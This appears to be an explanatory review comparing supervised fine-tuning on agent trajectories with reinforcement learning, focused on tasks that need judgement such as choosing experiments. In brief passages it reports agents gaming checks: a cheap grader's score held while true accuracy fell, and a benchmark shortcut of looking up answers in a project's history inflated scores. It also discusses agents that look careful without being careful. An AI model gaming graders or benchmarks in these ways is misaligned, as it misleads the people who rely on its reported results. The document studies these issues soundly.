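# Supervised fine-tuning on high-quality agent trajectories and its limits on tasks that need judgement

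## Trajectories, imitation, rewards and graders

Supervised fine-tuning on agent trajectories teaches a language model to carry out tasks by training it to reproduce records of good work. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities. It works as an agent when other software runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the text from which it continues. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, from the instructions to the final result. A demonstration is a trajectory, produced by a person or a stronger model, that developers give to a model to imitate.

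The main alternative to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and a grader scores them. RL has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Plenty of other valuable work cannot be checked this way, such as deciding what to investigate next in a research project. SFT is the obvious method to try on such work because it needs no scores, but researchers disagree about how well it can train an agent to do it.

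### A trajectory line by line

Suppose a research team wants an agent to choose its next experiment. The team has retrained a small model on new data, and the model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems has dropped. A short demonstration might run like this:

| Line | Content | Who or what wrote it | Counts in the SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions: accuracy fell from 71% to 58% after the latest training run. There is budget for one more experiment. Choose it and give a reason. | Researcher | No |
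| 2 | Reasoning: the new data may be the cause, but something else may have changed as well. | Agent | Yes |
| 3 | Tool call: open the experiment log. | Agent | Yes |
| 4 | Tool output: run 14, new training data, one random seed. Test questions reworded the same day. | Log | No |
| 5 | Reasoning: two things changed at once, and the rewording alone could lower the score. | Agent | Yes |
| 6 | Tool call: look for any result of the old model on the reworded questions. | Agent | Yes |
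| 7 | Tool output: no results. | Results database | No |
| 8 | Final answer: test the old model on the reworded questions. If it also scores about 58%, the new data did not cause the drop. | Agent | Yes |

The agent makes its choice in line 8, but that choice depends mostly on lines 5 and 6. If the agent had not checked whether the old model had been given the new wording, it would have had no grounds for its answer.

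### Training on examples

SFT raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the demonstration. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, a study of agents that use tools over many turns, write the loss, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, in a form that for a single demonstration comes to

L(θ) = − Σ log πθ(hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁)

Here x is the instructions, hₙ is the n-th token of the demonstration, θ is the model's adjustable weights, and π is the policy, meaning the model treated as a rule for choosing the next token. The sum includes only tokens that the agent wrote. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61, so training pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of several training programmes, reports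 an uneventful SFT run in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. If the loss was averaged per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a demonstrated token rose from about 28% to about 74%.

The model reads the instructions and tool outputs, but the training code leaves them out of the sum. This is called masking. Instructions are masked because a user writes them, and nobody wants the agent to. Tool outputs are masked because the log and the database supply lines 4 and 7 when the agent is at work. An agent trained to write such lines might produce a plausible log entry instead of opening the log.

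Masking also has a drawback. *ACC* (2026), a paper on training with long contexts, calls it a "supervision blind spot" because tool outputs then affect the weights only indirectly, through the tokens that the agent writes later. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 trajectories of command-line work, in which tool outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. They compared the standard loss with one that also counted the outputs, and kept the instructions masked in both. After SFT, the two versions of the smaller model solved nearly the same share of 89 test tasks at the first attempt, 4.5% and 4.4%. After identical RL training, the version trained to predict outputs solved 7.2%, compared with 5.6% for the other. With the larger model, the version trained to predict outputs was slightly behind on first attempts and led only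 when it had several tries at each task.

These gaps are modest and were measured on small models, and masking remains the convention. But standard SFT also left the model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before fine-tuning. The agent in the running example has to choose experiments, which depends on anticipating what each one would show, so masking may hurt it more than an agent that follows a fixed procedure.

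### Training on scores

RL works from rollouts, which are attempts that the model samples for itself. In their survey of the two methods, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the general objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(πθ ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score r of the model's own attempts y. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, divides the probability that the trained model gives an attempt by the probability that the starting model gave it, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the trained model's attempts. An attempt that training has made ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues explain the penalty mainly in terms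 of stability, and some developers omit it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for training on science and mathematics questions, drops it because the trained model and a copy of the starting model would not both fit in the memory of the two processors available.

A raw score means little on its own. Six out of ten could be a triumph on a hard project and a poor result on an easy one. Older methods dealt with this by training a second model, the critic, to predict the score that the policy could expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the critic and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt receives an advantage. In the form that *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) sets out, this is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the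 agent attempts the task above four times and a grader marks its proposals out of ten:

| Proposed experiment | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Test the old model on the reworded questions | 9 | +1.60 |
| Repeat run 14 with a second random seed | 6 | 0 |
| Retrain on half of the new data | 5 | −0.53 |
| Try five different learning rates | 4 | −1.07 |

The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.87. The update makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the last two less likely. The second attempt scored exactly the average, so it contributes nothing to the update. GRPO typically gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training also reinforces any careless step in the winning attempt. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the method depends on variety in the scores. When all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.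 This happened in Verma's first run, which stayed at a score of zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet succeed at the task even once.

RL replaces SFT's examples with a score, but the two methods are mathematically closer than this suggests. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) shows that, when answers are either right or wrong, a simplified GRPO loss amounts to SFT on the model's own attempts, with a positive weight on the correct ones and a negative weight on the rest. Conversely, Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as RL with a reward that is positive when the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise.

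That hidden reward matters for a task such as choosing an experiment, because any proposal the demonstrator didn't make earns zero, whether it is foolish or just as good as the demonstrator's. Du and colleagues raise the same concern about tool use, where several trajectories may solve one problem but SFT can restrict the model to the recorded one.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the grader problem

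A grader is anything that scores an attempt, such as a person, a test suite or another model. A verifier is a grader that reliably checks an attempt against a known answer or a test. Whether a verifier exists depends on the task. A common way to sort tasks comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who separated "crisp" from "fuzzy" tasks on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024.

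*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines the distinction more fully. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can see whether there is a bus in a picture, though few people could write down what makes it a bus. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to judge, and on the hardest of them, according to the paper, people make systematic errors. Its examples include deciding which research directions deserve a team's resources. Choosing the next experiment is the same decision on a smaller scale.

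Judgement tasks are fuzzy tasks on which competent experts may disagree. The LessWrong forum post *benchmarking real work* attributes fuzziness to an unclear goal or to difficulty checking whether a clear goal has been met. The running example has both problems. There is no agreed measure of "the most informative experiment", and a team with budget for one experiment never finds out what the others would have shown.

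*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how much experts disagree on a task of this kind. It tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their differences in pairs, counting only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. The final test keeps 92 pairs on which a confident rater saw a wide gap in quality. On these pairs, estimated human accuracy is 77%, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%.

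From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreement to one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. These figures suggest that more careful reading would prevent the misreadings but leave much of the disagreement in place, although ten researchers are a small sample.

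RL needs a large number of expert judgements, even where an expert's opinion is worth having. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to write a plan for the best initial experiment on a given research proposal, a task very close to the running example. A stronger model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the stronger model's scores worked well, but it took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than eight years of full-time work to grade that many.

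The grader problem is the lack of an affordable grader whose scores track real quality on a given kind of task. Cheap graders are easy to find, but their scores can be misleading. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* says that Anthropic's researchers do not know how to evaluate research taste reliably, and suggests making supervised training data for it as one way around this.

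### Judgement as a testable claim

People often complain that SFT teaches pattern-matching rather than judgement. This is hard to check because both terms describe something inside the model. It is easier to test behaviour, by giving the agent two cases that look alike but call for different actions and checking whether it takes the right action in each.

Suppose we change one detail in line 4 of the trajectory above, so that the team reworded the test questions a month earlier, before it measured the 71%. The log stays nearly the same, but the old model has now already faced the new wording. Testing it again would use up the budget without telling the team anything new, so repeating run 14 with a second random seed becomes the better choice. An agent that has learned the rule "when accuracy drops and the log mentions reworded questions, re-test the old model" gets the original case right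 and the changed one wrong. If the test counts a pair only when both answers are right, this agent scores zero. Pairs that look different but call for the same action would catch an agent that reacts to unimportant details.

Current models lean on surface cues in this area. When Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences into the models' instructions, the models' written justifications often relied on simple heuristics, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their scoring guide included a warning against this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test covered only 18 pairs. Neither result involved fine-tuning, so it remains unknown whether training on demonstrations can overcome this reliance on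 surface cues.

Twin cases require someone who knows the right action in each, which is a smaller version of the grader problem. But a few hundred expert verdicts could be enough for a test of this kind, and its designers can hold back each pair until the experts agree on it.

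## The case that good demonstrations go most of the way

A demonstration carries much more information than a score. In RL, a forty-step attempt gets a single score for all its steps, while a demonstration of the same length gives the model a good next token at every point. The model can also learn from demonstrations of tasks it can't yet do, so SFT avoids the kind of stall that kept Verma's RL run at a score of zero.

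The strongest version of this view is that developers should spend their money on demonstrations first, and that RL will add little once the demonstrations are good and varied enough. The view is even more attractive for tasks that need judgement, because a researcher who cannot write down what makes an experiment informative can still choose an informative one and record how they chose it.

### From web pages to 33,000 trajectories

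Most demonstrations for agents now come from stronger models, while developers invent the tasks and discard bad attempts. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for a deep research agent, which answers hard questions by searching the web over many steps.

To create the tasks, a language model lists ordinary nouns, a search engine finds pages about each, and the model picks out obscure people, places and things that the pages mention. A search agent then records how each of these connects to others. A model uses the resulting network to write a question with a known answer, and removes clues that would make the search too easy. One question starts from a material that desert monsters drop in a video game, passes through an achievement in a second game, and ends at a recipe called "Sword in the Stone". The process produced 66,000 questions. In a sample of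 5,000, the agent made an average of 11.2 tool calls per question.

Proprietary models then attempt the questions on the live web. They can search, read pages, look things up in Wikipedia and run Python code. Four filters decide which attempts to keep:

1. **Tool results.** The attempt goes if a tool returned nothing or an error.
2. **Format.** Every piece of reasoning and every tool call must follow the required layout.
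3. **Answer.** A language model compares the final answer with the known one and ignores differences of wording.
4. **Process.** A language model reads the whole trajectory for faults such as invented search results, or an assumption that the agent kept after finding evidence against it.

Zhou and colleagues also drop attempts longer than 131,072 tokens and those shorter than 8,192, which usually come from questions that were too easy. About 33,000 trajectories remain, including a few from other public datasets to maintain skills such as running code.

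Two of the four filters are graders, and the third works only because each question came with an answer. A team that wanted demonstrations of choosing experiments would have no answers to compare against, so it would depend on the fourth filter.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on these trajectories. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of attempts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. A language model had scored the attempts, so only the first row below shows the effect of demonstrations alone. The RL-trained agents in the table learned partly from new attempts on the live web. The numbers are percentages of correct answers on four sets of web research questions.

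| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | SFT only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker, 8B | SFT, then DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer, 8B | Includes online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 58.0 |
| WebSailor, 32B | Includes online RL | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | not given |

Trained only on demonstrations, OffSeeker matches WebExplorer, an RL-trained agent of the same size, on GAIA and slightly beats it on WebWalkerQA. It also comes close to WebSailor, an agent four times its size, on both versions of BrowseComp. But WebExplorer has a clear lead on both BrowseComp versions, and DPO doesn't close the gap. The agents also differ in their training questions and, in WebSailor's case, in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

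Cost is a large part of the argument in *OffSeeker*. In a trial, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues report no search cost for their own training, but this excludes the cost of collecting the trajectories. At their price of one dollar per thousand searches, 33,000 trajectories with about 11 searches each would cost roughly $370, before fees for the proprietary models. The saving comes from reuse, because one team pays to collect the trajectories once and every other team can train on them.

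Adding more trajectories also brings diminishing returns. Training on the first 2,000 gave a score of 19.7% on BrowseComp-ZH, and training on the full set, about sixteen times larger, raised it to 24.2%.

### Keeping the good steps of failed attempts

Filters of this kind throw away a whole trajectory for one fault, which on hard tasks can mean throwing away most of the data. In SWE-smith, a public collection of software trajectories, 61% of attempts failed their tests. The usual practice, rejection sampling, is to train only on the other 39%.

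JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post of June 2026, describes a way to train on failed trajectories too. A second model, the critic, reads each failed trajectory once and labels its steps. In the post's example, the agent's third step opens an irrelevant file, its fourth starts changing code before it has reproduced the bug, and its seventh corrects an error made in the fifth. The training code masks harmful steps, such as the fourth, in the same way as tool outputs. The mistake therefore stays in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it and still learns from any recovery that follows.

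Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in a paper of the same title, give the loss, which for one trajectory comes to

L(θ) = − Σₜ wₜ Σⱼ log πθ(aₜⱼ | everything before it)

Here aₜⱼ is the j-th token of the agent's step t, and wₜ is 0 if the step is harmful and 1 otherwise. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary SFT loss.

Researchers drew 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from SWE-smith and paid $660 to have Claude 4 Sonnet label the failed ones. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on different mixtures of this data and tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, with tests that check each fix.

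| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed trajectories | 27.7% |
| Failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed, no masking | 28.5% |
| Successful trajectories | 30.9% |
| Successful, plus failed with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Successful and failed, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

The gain over rejection sampling is small, from 30.9% to 32.2%, and it took twice as many trajectories. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by almost as much, 1.1 points on average. The critic is also weak and caught only 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labelled sample. When Slinko and colleagues let it mask steps in successful trajectories too, the score fell.

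The second row of the table matters more. Training only on failed trajectories improved the model by 20.7 points, compared with 23.9 for successful ones. JetBrains Research attributes this to the quality of the teacher, since a stronger model shows how to explore a project, use the tools and reason about their output even when its final fix is wrong. If so, the student mostly learns a way of working here, which it can also learn from failed attempts.

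### Agents trained only on demonstrations

Software work gives the best evidence on how far SFT can go alone, because tests score every team's agent the same way. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to resolve software issues. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) and *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for command-line work. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a very small set of well-chosen demonstrations is enough.

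| Study | Model | Demonstrations | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% to 42.2% |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 18,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% to 52.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 15,300 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 3.5% to 24.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | about 32,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | up 11.9 points |
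| Xiao and colleagues | GLM-4.5 (355B) | 78 | AgencyBench | 45.1% to 73.5% |

Tao and colleagues compare their larger agent with DeepSWE, an agent of the same size trained with RL. DeepSWE resolved 42.2% of the issues, ten points less than their agent. The real gap is probably larger, because they stopped their agent from looking up the answer in a project's later history, a shortcut that may have inflated earlier scores. But their agent learned from a teacher with 480 billion parameters, while RL needs no teacher, so the comparison partly measures the value of having a much stronger model to copy.

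Their demonstrations had also been checked with tests. About 14,000 of the 18,000 solved the task completely, and the others at least found the right file. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) used no tests. They asked a teacher model to make a vaguely described improvement to a piece of code, write up the change as a request, and then attempt the request from scratch. They compared the two versions line by line and could keep an attempt that reproduced, for example, half of the original lines. Their 32-billion-parameter agent reached 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. At the scales they tried, stricter checking made almost no difference to the student's performance. This is encouraging for tasks without tests, although it probably depends on the teacher usually being competent at the task.

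Later SFT-only agents have scored higher. The comparison of agents in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists one, OpenSWE-32B, at 62.4%. But the gains seem to shrink when the starting model is already a good agent. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), SFT raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 41.2% to 46.8%, a much smaller gain than Yang and colleagues achieved with an older model.

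The model that scores highest on a benchmark doesn't always produce the best demonstrations. Yang and colleagues took 8,100 tasks that four teacher models had all solved and trained the same student models on each teacher's solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest benchmark score of the four teachers, 69.4%, but its solutions produced the worst students. The larger student scored 15.5% when trained on Claude's solutions and 20.6% when trained on those of DeepSeek-V3.2, which itself scored only 39.3%.

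Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a teacher checks the environment before acting. DeepSeek-V3.2 had first inspected the relevant file or folder for 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which often went straight to the solution. Among DeepSeek's solutions to the same tasks, those with more inspection also trained better students. In the running example, the corresponding step is the search for an old result on the reworded questions. A brilliant researcher might skip that search and guess the answer, but a student would learn very little from a record of that guess.

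Xiao and colleagues make the strongest claim for careful selection. They collected 78 tasks from software development and research, and four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on each task until it was completed successfully. GLM-4.5 scored 73.5% on AgencyBench after training on the resulting trajectories, compared with 47.8% after training on 10,000 trajectories from another dataset.

There are good reasons to read this result narrowly. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build the board game Gomoku in stages, and Xiao and colleagues print a query for the same task as an example of their own. If the tasks count equally, that overlap could explain at most 10 of the 28 points gained, but it suggests that the training and test tasks were closely similar. The students also recorded their demonstrations in the test's command-line environment. On other benchmarks, without that environment, the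 model's average rose only from 48.7% to about 50%. The 78 demonstrations seem to have taught a capable model useful habits for working in one setting, but not new skills.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gives firmer evidence for selecting trajectories carefully. Training on its 1,800 trajectories, which were curated step by step using the known fix, raised scores on SWE-bench tests by up to 10.8 points over ordinary outcome filtering. Developers who want a broad agent still use far more data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 trajectories for SFT.

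### What RL added after 1,200 demonstrations

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks to measure how much RL adds to the same model after the same demonstrations. The earlier comparisons between teams cannot show this.

Each task presents a faulty AI training run, with its settings, performance summaries and log extracts. The model must name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program works out the right values and scores the answer between 0 and 1, with partial credit. Sagtani and Garg used 1,200 tasks for training, each with a perfect answer as its demonstration. They kept the rest for testing: 236 ordinary tasks, 200 hard ones, and 241 "out-of-distribution" ones, which use wordings and variants of the faults that never appeared in training.

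In a pilot, one pass through the demonstrations raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.311 to 0.785 on the hard tasks, while fifteen steps of GRPO without demonstrations left it at 0.314. Sagtani and Garg had planned to ask whether a model learns better from SFT or RL, but after this result they asked what RL adds once SFT is done. Before the main run, they wrote down how they would measure and describe the answer.

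| Training in the main run | Hard tasks | Out-of-distribution tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| 60 steps of GRPO | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Two passes of SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Two passes of SFT, then 60 steps of GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The planned analysis covered tasks that require a calculation or involve faults that affect one another. On the hard tasks of these kinds, RL added 0.22 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the out-of-distribution ones, it added 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68). RL therefore produced no detectable gain on familiar tasks and a very small gain on less familiar ones.

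Sagtani and Garg suggest that RL had little to learn from because the model's remaining errors were so consistent. Of the 160 hard tasks that SFT had not fully solved, 95 received the same score on all three test attempts, and GRPO cannot learn from a group of attempts with identical scores.

The experiment is careful, but its conditions favour SFT. The demonstrations were flawless because the program that generated the tasks also generated the answers. Each demonstration was a single structured answer, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can recover from a bad step partway through a long task. The RL stage was also short. Its 60 steps, at 16 tasks each, covered 960 tasks, which is less than one pass through the training set, while SFT had made two passes. Sagtani and Garg limit their claim to this scale and note that they used one small model, one RL algorithm and one training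 seed.

Every task here involves diagnosing a training run and has a known answer, unlike choosing the next experiment. The tasks closest to requiring judgement are traps, in which a prominent line in the log points to the wrong fault. In the pilot, SFT raised the score on these from 0.100 to 1.000 on the ordinary test set. But the same program built the traps for both training and testing, so the model may only have learned to recognize that program's traps. Twin cases, in which the same prominent line sometimes points to the true fault, would show whether it had.

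### Imitation as a floor

If a task has no known answer, a demonstration can only be as good as the person who gave it. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, argues that this may be enough. The post answers critics who expect AI systems to repeat their trainers' mistakes in research that nobody knows how to evaluate. Clymer's main proposal uses human graders, and imitation comes in as a baseline in case the graders are biased. The argument runs as follows:

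1. Developers choose the most reasonable people they can find, from every ideological camp.
2. They train agents to predict what these people would do.
3. The agents do research for a long time and debate one another.
4. If the agents are faithful copies, trusting them is at least as good as trusting the people.
5. Trusting people was the best alternative anyway, so the developers have lost nothing.

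The argument holds even if the people being imitated are sometimes wrong. If an agent chose experiments exactly as a team's best researcher would, it would share that researcher's blind spots, but the team would be no worse off for using it and could run many copies at once. Clymer adds that if the developers want less biased advisers, they can ask the agents to work out how to build them.

This argument depends on the copies being faithful, which several replies to the post dispute. One commenter expects something much weaker, and thinks that if machine learning could produce faithful simulations of people, alignment would already be more or less solved. Another objection is that an agent trained to look like a careful thinker may produce what the critics call "slop", work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Clymer replies that agents that really try to find subtle errors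 will find them as well as people do. But this assumes what the critics dispute, that the agents have learned to be careful as well as to look careful.

A third criticism concerns drift over time. Clymer argues in the discussion that human institutions are messy too but still tend to correct themselves, and expects that developers can make AI agents better aligned than people typically are. A commenter objects that people's aims change over the years in familiar ways, whereas AI systems could drift in much stranger ones. If so, a copy that is accurate for a day might not stay accurate through years of research. Even a commenter who likes the idea of imitating many particular researchers is unsure whether the copies could do novel research, and would use them to review the work of less human-like systems.

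Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different difficulty in his writing on mimicry in the 2010s. A system whose abilities differ from a person's may do badly by copying that person's actions, even if it could have reached the same goal in its own way. Similarly, the student models of Claude Opus 4.6 copied short, direct solutions without the ability that made them work. The larger student solved 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

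Shen and colleagues found that about 8,000 trajectories from a single software project were enough for a student to equal its teacher on that project. They also say that a student's performance is largely bounded by its teacher's, so imitation tends to limit the student to about the level that Clymer hopes will be the minimum. An equal score also doesn't prove that the student works the way the teacher does, which the argument requires once nobody can check the results.

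Clymer's conclusion holds "to the extent" that the copies are faithful, but trustworthiness may not rise in proportion to faithfulness. An agent that copies 95% of a careful researcher's behaviour could be missing the 5% that consists of checking. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of leaving steps out of the training loss. When they chose the steps at random, the student's score fell from 20.6% to 19.1%. When they left out the same number of steps but chose ones in which the teacher inspected something relevant before acting, it fell to 17.2%. The second student did worse because of which steps were left out. So the argument for a floor is valid, but developers can rely on it only after they have measured how faithful their agents are on the kind of decision they want to hand over.

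### The bar for reinforcement learning

In *SWE-Lego*, demonstrations quickly taught the agent the format, the tools and the order of work, but were slower to teach it to decide what was wrong, which is the part closest to judgement. Tao and colleagues sorted their smaller agent's failures after each of four passes through the training data. Early on, the most common failure, at 39%, was failing to reproduce the bug at all. This type disappeared after the first pass. Next the agent tended to run out of turns, which accounted for 35% of failures. By the end, most of the remaining failures came from looking in the wrong place or writing the wrong fix.

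SFT still gives RL a much better starting point. In Sagtani and Garg's main run, 60 steps of GRPO on the untrained model gained 3.0 points on the out-of-distribution tasks, while SFT gained 51.5. They conclude that an RL-trained agent should be compared with the same model after SFT. Researchers often compare it with the model before any fine-tuning, which credits RL with gains that came from the demonstrations. In their own experiment, those gains were 51.5 of the 51.8 points.

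Zhou and colleagues collected results from other teams, including scores before and after RL for two agents. RL barely changed DeepDive-9B's scores, which went from 15.7% to 15.1% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 5.6% to 6.3% on BrowseComp. WebSailor-v2, a larger agent, went from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 24.4% to 35.3% on BrowseComp.

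## The case that training on rewards does what imitation cannot

Gains like WebSailor-v2's suggest that an agent can sometimes learn from rewards what it had not learned from demonstrations. Researchers have offered three main explanations. An agent that only imitates gets no practice in dealing with its own mistakes. It can't tell its better demonstrations from its worse ones. It also has to learn how to do a task, although learning to recognise success might be easier. Mathematical results support all three explanations, but only under conditions that tasks needing judgement may not meet.

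### Mistakes that no demonstration covers

Suppose the agent in the running example misreads the log, decides that the new training data caused the drop in accuracy, and starts searching the data for faulty examples. The demonstrators read the log correctly, so none of them showed what to do after misreading it. The agent is now more likely to make a second mistake, which would take it even further from the situations in its training. Researchers call this compounding error. It results from covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the agent's own actions lead to.

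If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, the chance that a 100-step run contains no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase how long an agent can run without a mistake. An agent that is right on 99% of its steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, this rises to about 690 steps.

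A run doesn't have to be perfect, though, so the effect of each mistake matters too. If the agent gets back on course at once, it takes one bad step per 100 on average. If its first mistake spoils every later step, it takes about 11 bad steps in a 50-step run and 37, more than three times as many, in a 100-step run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in 2010:

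J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π is the imitator, π* is the expert and T is the number of steps. The error rate ε is how often the imitator departs from the expert in situations that the expert reached. T is squared because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps. On some problems the imitator's extra cost does grow this fast.

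Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator acts, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the imitator and repeat. Apart from a small constant, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Now ε is the error rate in the imitator's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, which allows for all 100 steps being wasted. If the expert needs at most five extra steps to recover from a mistake, uTε is 5.

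But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, and then expert correction doesn't improve the bound. For example, a team with budget for only one experiment can't recover from running the wrong one. Correction can still help its agent with the steps before that choice, such as reading the log.

### Whether the bound applies to language models

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that imitation doesn't have to suffer from quadratic growth. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step. The SFT loss, however, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a demonstration, so it fits the probability of the whole trajectory. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

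J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is now the total reward, R is the largest total reward possible, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of different policies the model could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so if a task earns a single reward at the end, a longer version needs no more demonstrations, provided that the set of policies stays the same size. The result requires a model that can represent the expert exactly. It also works best when the model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do.

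In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with episode length. It did grow on a small language task, closing a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise another doubt in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A language model can only add tokens to its text, so it's unclear how it could learn to recover from a mistake without being given a way to backtrack. An agent with tools can backtrack by reversing an edit, opening the log again or writing that its earlier conclusion was wrong. But the mistake stays in its context, and Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their earlier ones are in the context. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but letting them reason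 before answering reduced it.

Many agent projects also fail the condition that the model can represent the expert, because developers often train a small student on a much larger teacher's trajectories. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that errors can then grow with trajectory length again. They measure the distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole trajectories. In some cases the best possible student has a distance of ε², but SFT produces one whose distance is roughly ε² multiplied by the number of steps. No loss that adds up errors step by step can rule out this growth, including the losses used with expert correction.

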